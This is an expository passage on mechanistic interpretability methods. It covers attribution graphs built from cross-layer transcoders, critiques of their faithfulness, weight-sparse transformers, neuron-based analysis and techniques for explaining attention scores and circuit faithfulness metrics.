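The circuits described so far consist of attention heads, MLP layers and the edges between them, and most describe the model's average behavior over many similar prompts. An attribution graph is a circuit for one output on one prompt. Its nodes are much smaller units called features, each ideally responding to one recognizable concept, such as "Texas". Anthropic published the method in March 2025. Like an attribution method, an attribution graph is meant to explain why the model gave a particular output, but it is also meant to show the steps between the prompt and that output.

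### Why heads and layers are coarse units

An MLP layer takes part in nearly everything a model does, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that such large components play many unrelated roles in different texts. Finding that layer 9 mattered for a prompt therefore tells us little about what it did there. Neurons, the thousands of numbers that an MLP layer computes, are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

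A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes it as wider than the original layer, with only a few units active at a time. Its units are the features, and many match concepts that people can name. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, also find features, but they break down the values at one point in the model rather than the computation that produced them. Because a transcoder goes from a layer's input to its output, it replaces the layer's nonlinear step, which makes it much easier to calculate how one feature affects another.

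### A replacement for the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

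JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps the features sparse:

$$\lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins everything feature $i$ writes to all the layers into one vector. Critics later argued that joining the layers this way distorts the explanations.

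The team trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku, the larger model, had 30 million, about 235 of which were active. Its reconstructions were less accurate, with an average error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model.

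Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the small model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. Even so, a replacement that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answers by itself.

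For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at every layer and position, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream at their values from this run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

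### What the edges mean

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge from a source node $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. This connection covers every direct route, either along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of attention heads, but not routes through other features.

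Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from two other features and an error term. A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to the "Texas" feature, so its edge has a weight of 2. A "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3, so its edge has a weight of 0.6. The error term's edge has a weight of -0.1. The input to the "Texas" feature is the sum of these weights, 2.5, and the feature is active if that exceeds its threshold.

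The connection strength is also a derivative, the rate at which the target's input changes with the source's activation. The edge weight is therefore gradient times input again, with one feature as the input and another as the output. Between two features, this calculation is exact, but only for the local replacement model. Freezing the attention weights and replacing the MLP layers removes every nonlinear step between the features, so saturation can't distort an individual edge. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what a head copied from one position to another but not why it attended there, which later work on attention tries to explain.

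### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To shrink it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

contains the total influence of each node on every other, over routes of any length. For example, if "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 through this route. Attention rollout multiplies attention weights along routes in the same way. Absolute values also mean that two routes with opposite effects add up here, although they would cancel out in the model.

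The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes with about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most important edges between them. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while lowering the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features that are still in the graph. In one graph, for a made-up acronym, looser pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

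A person then groups features that play the same role into supernodes, because no automatic method worked well enough. When the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to different uses of the word "digital". They are grouped together because only the word's first letter matters here. Grouping also makes up for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

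### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorized a link between the words in the prompt and the answer.

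In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because it promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". The model used both this path and a shortcut to the answer that bypasses "Texas".

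An attribution method could show that "Dallas" and "capital" both mattered, but it couldn't score "Texas", because the word isn't in the prompt.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. They inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations.

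| Intervention in Haiku | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" barely changes | Capitals of other states |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" barely changes | – |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | – | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | "Sacramento" |

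For the last test, the researchers took the "California" features from a second prompt, which asks about the state containing Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some required stronger activations.

The swap is better evidence than the inhibitions. Damaging almost any important part of a model can stop it from saying "Austin", but it is hard to see why the model would switch to the capital of California unless later layers use these features to represent the state. The test doesn't show how much the original answer depended on "Texas" and how much on the shortcut.

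### How far to trust the graphs

Graphs and interventions agree partly because of how the interventions are run. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer and keep the attention weights fixed. Within that range, the effect of one feature on the next is the same linear calculation that produced the edge. The real test is whether later steps, and above all the model's answer, change as expected. The team also used strong interventions because setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, which they attribute partly to mechanisms that the features capture incompletely.

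On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how the features downstream reacted. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. The researchers also made the same changes in the small model and in its local replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The agreement worsened with each further layer, and predictions about the size of an effect became especially unreliable. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about a step between nearby layers than about a long chain, unless researchers test the chain directly, as they did for Dallas.

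Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and the team says that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method failed on a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have nothing leading into them, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. If Haiku invents a fact about someone, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them unless a researcher already suspects they matter.

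The method also takes more compute and human effort than attribution. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and about 3,800 hours for the 9B version. Each model needs this training only once, but a person still has to interpret every graph. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, several groups have since built their own versions for open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

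*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already knew. The startup Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that raise the probability of years after the starting year and lower the probability of years before it. The transcoder had features that promote larger numbers, but some of them ignored the starting year. The most influential one promoted years above 60 even when the war began in 1790, so it could favor a wrong answer such as 1762. Another feature was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. The transcoder may have split one general comparison into many narrow rules that each work on part of the range.

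### Does the training reward skipped steps?

In February 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raised a more basic objection, that the training favors transcoders which leave out real intermediate steps. The researchers built a network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The inputs are 1 for true and -1 for false. The first layer has four neurons,

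$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

and the second layer has one, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one of the two XORs is true, the sum is 1 and i is 0. The network therefore needs two steps, and without the second neuron it has no answer at all.

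The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but used no features in the second layer. It had instead learned a lookup table in the first layer, where four features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote the final result directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show one step where the network takes two. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, captured both steps.

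The proposed explanation is that writing to additional layers adds very little to a feature's sparsity penalty. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The penalty depends on the length of the concatenated vectors, which is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$. Four separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of 4. An early feature that writes the results of later steps therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features that represents those steps.

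The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but were spread fairly evenly across layers in per-layer graphs.

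The two tools can also lead to different explanations for the same output. Gemma continues the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorization, because its links ran almost straight from the earliest layers to the answer. The per-layer graph also contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting these features made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 others, so they aren't specific to the licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features.

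Commenters questioned how much this proves. One argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test with inputs other than 1 and -1. The researchers agreed that this would be useful, but replied that two multiplication methods can give the same result for every pair of numbers and still be different procedures. Another commenter said the licence example might just be one missed feature. The researchers answered that their theory predicts such omissions and that they were working on more cases. They also concede that the toy network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy, and that Gemma may have memorized the licence, with the intermediate step being an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

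The researchers thought the most promising remedy was to penalize what a feature writes to each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to four layers would be 4 instead of 2. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. This was an informal test of one model, but it suggests that the reduced penalty for writing to many layers isn't the whole explanation.

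Ameisen and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into its first layer. This made the graph much easier to read but hid features for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" that activated each other in turn. They write that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the model also has this back-and-forth activation.

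The objection doesn't undermine the Dallas result, since a bias towards skipping steps would remove "Texas" from the graph rather than add it, and the swap to California tested that step in Haiku itself. But the bias does mean that a graph with no intermediate steps is weak evidence that the model answered from memory.

### Training a model to be readable

Another way to deal with superposition is to train a model that has less of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. So few connections make it hard to spread a concept across many neurons.

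They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks by learning a mask over individual neurons and channels and replacing each one outside the circuit with its mean value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the parts in a circuit made the model much worse at that circuit's task.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark. Unlike an attribution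 graph, this circuit explains where the head attends, and it applies to every prompt of this kind.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues inferred that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

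However, the models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. They haven't scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and each of the three circuits they explained took a researcher about a day. Gao's summary of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum (2025) describes the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many single weights in such models have a meaning people can describe, which isn't true of ordinary models.

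A circuit from a different model can't explain why an existing chatbot gave an answer. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal values. The results are preliminary, and the bridged sparse model is another replacement that may work differently from the original.

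### The model's own neurons

Goodfire now argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says the field misread the classic examples of superposition. The best known is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

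Cammarata proposes instead that neurons grow outwards from one meaning to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new estimates depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

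More systematic evidence followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so a small share of the activations does most of the work. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were accurate:

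- A second model that saw only the description could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the second model's guesses stood in for the neuron's strong activations, they repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that such a repair could achieve.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

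The first result is the easiest to achieve, because random text is seldom related to a neuron's topic. Knowing that a neuron concerns American places might be enough to recognize it as a neuron for Colorado. The second result is stronger, since the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use, but it covers only strong activations.

If neurons are good enough units, an attribution graph needs neither a transcoder nor error terms for the MLP layers, and the objection about skipped steps no longer applies. Ameisen and colleagues tried neurons in 2025, with weak activations set to zero, and transcoders did substantially better on every measure. But their comparison used the small 18-layer model, and Cammarata argues that newer designs have made neurons easier to interpret. Nobody has yet settled the question by comparing the two kinds of graph on the same recent model.

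Other researchers have been sceptical. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the October essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2024 transcoder paper, also disputes the claim. All three responded to the essay before the November measurements appeared. Those measurements partly address Potts's criticism but address Hilton's less, because a reliable description of each neuron doesn't explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

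## Can circuits explain why a model attends where it does?

Neither an attention map nor an attribution graph shows why a head attended to a particular position. The map shows where the head attended, and the graph, which freezes attention weights, shows what the head copied from there.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". In the attribution graph, features on the tokens of option B lead almost directly to the output "B". The graph therefore shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it singled out that option. They found many prompts where this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

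### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head's QK circuit computes a score for each pair of positions. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues introduced QK attribution, which breaks this score down into features. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual vector at each position as a sum of features. The score multiplies two such vectors, so it becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

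$$\text{score}_{i,j} = x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_m \sum_n s_m\, t_n \left( v_m\, W_{QK}\, v_n^\top \right)$$

Here $s_m$ is the activation of feature $m$ at position $i$, which the head attends from, and $t_n$ is the activation of feature $n$ at position $j$, which it attends to. The features' vectors are $v_m$ and $v_n$. The sum is exact because a constant bias and the autoencoder's error count as extra features on each side.

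Suppose two features are active at the end of the multiple-choice prompt and two at "1945". With made-up numbers, the four pairs contribute as follows:

| | "Correct answer" (activation 3) | "Year" (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **"Multiple-choice answer due" (activation 2)** | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| **"Open bracket" (activation 1)** | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × (-0.2) = -0.2 |

The score is 3, and nearly all of it comes from one pair. Suppose each of the two wrong options has a "wrong answer" feature that brings its score to -1.8. If the head attends only to the three options, the softmax gives "1945" a weight of 98%. Without the "correct answer" feature, the score of "1945" would fall to 0, but its weight would still be 75% because the other two options score lower.

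QK attribution explains the attention score exactly but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Working with scores does avoid the saturated softmax that can mislead gradients, because the softmax has not yet compressed the score.

### Finding the heads that matter

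A model has many heads, so Kamath and colleagues also need to know which head's score to explain. For each edge in the graph, they calculate how much of it passes through each head. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so those parts of the graph may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

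On the World War II question, a fairly small group of heads carried the information about option B. Their attention scores came mainly from "correct answer" features on the option's tokens. These features interacted with the constant bias at the final position, and more strongly with features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore seem to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the prompt calls for one. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, and the model's answer changed accordingly.

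This fills the gap in the original graph but leaves a new one. The "correct answer" features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but error terms hide how that information reaches them from the question.

In a second case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the color of bananas and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. In both graphs, similar features on "banana" fed into the answer, but through different heads. One group, the concordance heads, attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and the other, the discordance heads, does so when they don't. Neither an attention map nor an ordinary attribution graph could easily show this difference, and an average over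 all heads could look much the same for both questions.

For the question about yellow, they then changed only the input to these heads' queries, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they don't only check colors.

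However, the heads can compensate for each other. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to change the input to between 3% and 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

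### Fewer directions instead of more pairs

The number of feature pairs grows quadratically with the number of active features. With 200 active features at each position, a single attention score has 40,000 terms, and with 400 it has 160,000. Each head has a separate list of terms for every pair of positions. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest, which works well only if a few pairs account for most of the score.

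In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe an early attempt to reduce the number of interactions between query and key features. They learn separate features for a head's queries and keys, and let each query feature interact only with the key feature that has the same index. A head with 200 features of each kind then has 200 interaction terms instead of 40,000. They call their results preliminary.

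Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a concept that a person has chosen and look for the directions through which it affects a head's attention. For each query $q$, they take one key $k^+$ that matches it on the concept and another, $k^-$, that doesn't, and keep everything else as similar as possible. They then average the products of query and key in each group and subtract:

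$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^\top\right]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates. The first is 1 for fruit and -1 for animals, and the second is always 1. For a fruit query (1, 1), the matching key is (1, 1) and the other is (-1, 1). For an animal query (-1, 1), the two keys swap roles. The differences for the two queries and their average are

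$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the coordinate for the category is left. For real attention heads, Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by strength. The rank is the number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and it is the number of dimensions the concept occupies.

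They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, had a rank of 1. Swapping two tokens' values in the resulting five dimensions moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, much more effectively than swapping their values in five random dimensions. Some of the attention stayed where it was, so these heads also use information outside these five dimensions.

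They also studied prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds, say, the jam. The relevant heads used both the object's place in the sequence (rank 2 or 3) and its identity (rank 9 or 10). Changing either moved some attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

The method needs no feature dictionary, but researchers have to know in advance what to look for. In tests on small trained heads, it recovered the correct ranks only when the head had enough dimensions to keep the concepts separate, and it could not separate concepts that had to share dimensions.

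### Tracing the signals behind each attention decision

ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), applies SVD directly to a head's QK matrix and doesn't require a concept to be chosen first. It relies on the observation that the resulting directions often align with meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studies this alignment in a simplified setting where a head should attend only when particular pairs of features are present.

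ACC++ explains one attention weight at a time:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens where it attends strongly from one to the other.
2. Split the residual vector at each of the two tokens into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Split each output along the directions of the QK matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Score the candidates with integrated gradients, then remove them in order of their scores until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

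The removed signals are the explanation for the attention weight. To build a circuit for one prompt, ACC++ starts with the heads that directly affect the answer, then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them signals. It needs only one run of the model, with no corrupted prompts or transcoder. However, it ranks the signals with a gradient attribution method, using an attention weight as the output to be explained.

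ACC, the predecessor of ACC++, chose components and directions separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. ACC++ uses the real softmax, so it accounts for the competition between tokens that QK attribution leaves out. Its circuits are also much smaller. The table shows the average number of edges per prompt.

| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (Mary and John) | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
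| Names | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Later years ("The war lasted from...") | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| "He" or "she" | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |

A smaller circuit is easier to read but can leave out real causes. If two signals both raise a head's attention to a token, and removing the stronger one alone brings the attention weight below the threshold, the weaker one is left out of the circuit. The test shows that the head wouldn't have attended as it did without the listed signals, but not that those signals are sufficient.

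Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal based on texts where it was strong. They counted a signal as interpretable if, in a second check, the description matched such texts more often than random ones. By this fairly low standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small and 50% in Pythia-160M, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three.

ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it finds that MLP layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 look for geographic associations. The head then attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The circuit names the exact head, which Anthropic's graph for Haiku didn't, but it doesn't show what caused MLP layer 17 to write that signal.

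### One task, several circuits

ACC++ produces a circuit for each prompt, so Franco and colleagues could check whether prompts for the same task share a circuit. They compared the edges and directions of circuits for prompts that require picking the right name, using 15 wordings and both orders of the two names.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more groups, which depended on the wording. An average circuit for the task would hide both patterns.

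The two groups in GPT-2 small share many heads, including the name mover 9.9, but this head receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, this cue can't work, and head 9.9 uses more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. Wang and colleagues' single account of the task leaves out this difference.

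The same pattern appeared across languages in the multilingual model mGPT, where circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used the same components but partly different signals. Knowing which heads a model uses is therefore not enough to know how it solves a particular prompt. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.88 between language distance and circuit distance, though this rests on only six pairs of languages.

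### When a behaviour is spread over several heads

All these methods explain the attention of one head at a time, but a head may not be the right unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained features that could draw on any combination of heads in a layer, and compared them with features each tied to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret.

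Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, trained so that each input needs only a few of them. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher would normally call it the previous-token head. But the pair of query and key pieces behind this behaviour also acts in other heads of the layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no visible effect on that attention.

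Other researchers replace the attention layers with new units, as transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used units called Lorsa to recover an induction circuit in a two-layer model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the Neuronpedia platform can now build graphs with Lorsa units for Qwen3-1.7B and list the feature pairs behind each unit's attention. These graphs cover both attention and MLP layers, but they describe a replacement for the model, so, as with transcoders, they may not be faithful to the original.

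### What one head does across many texts

An explanation from one prompt can also be too narrow. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows where a head attends across a large collection of texts, along with QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They used it to re-examine a head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where the head was most active contained such a question. The head seems to have the more general role of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues still can't describe this role precisely enough to test it on every example.

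Another head does at least three unrelated things. It connects line breaks, the parts of long words, and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". QK attributions for individual years suggested that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The attributions had broken down individual scores correctly but had not revealed this cutoff.

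Their last example shows why an attention weight can need its own explanation. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An attention map would make "a" look like the important word. QK attribution shows that the head responds to a "Zambian" feature at that position, which an earlier head put there after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, which fits the head's tendency to connect places that don't belong together. Identifying "chikumbuso" as the word that mattered required the feature pairs, a second head and a test with changed text.

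## Does a circuit that passes the tests show how the model works?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness score, which was 87% for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Since 2024, several groups have examined how much this score proves by replacing the rest of the model in different ways, comparing circuits of equal size, trying circuits on other tasks and wordings, and searching for alternative circuits in the same model.

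### The score depends on the replacement

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make, including whether to replace whole components or single edges, which values to insert, and whether to treat each token position separately. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviews made the same choices.

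Miller and colleagues then retested the name circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of edges but tested by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller's team replaced edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the method that best fits the original hypothesis, the median score rose well above 100%. The score fell when they inserted values from another prompt instead of averages, and also when they ignored token positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

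A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here would give 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Dividing first also gave much higher scores in the real data. The middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

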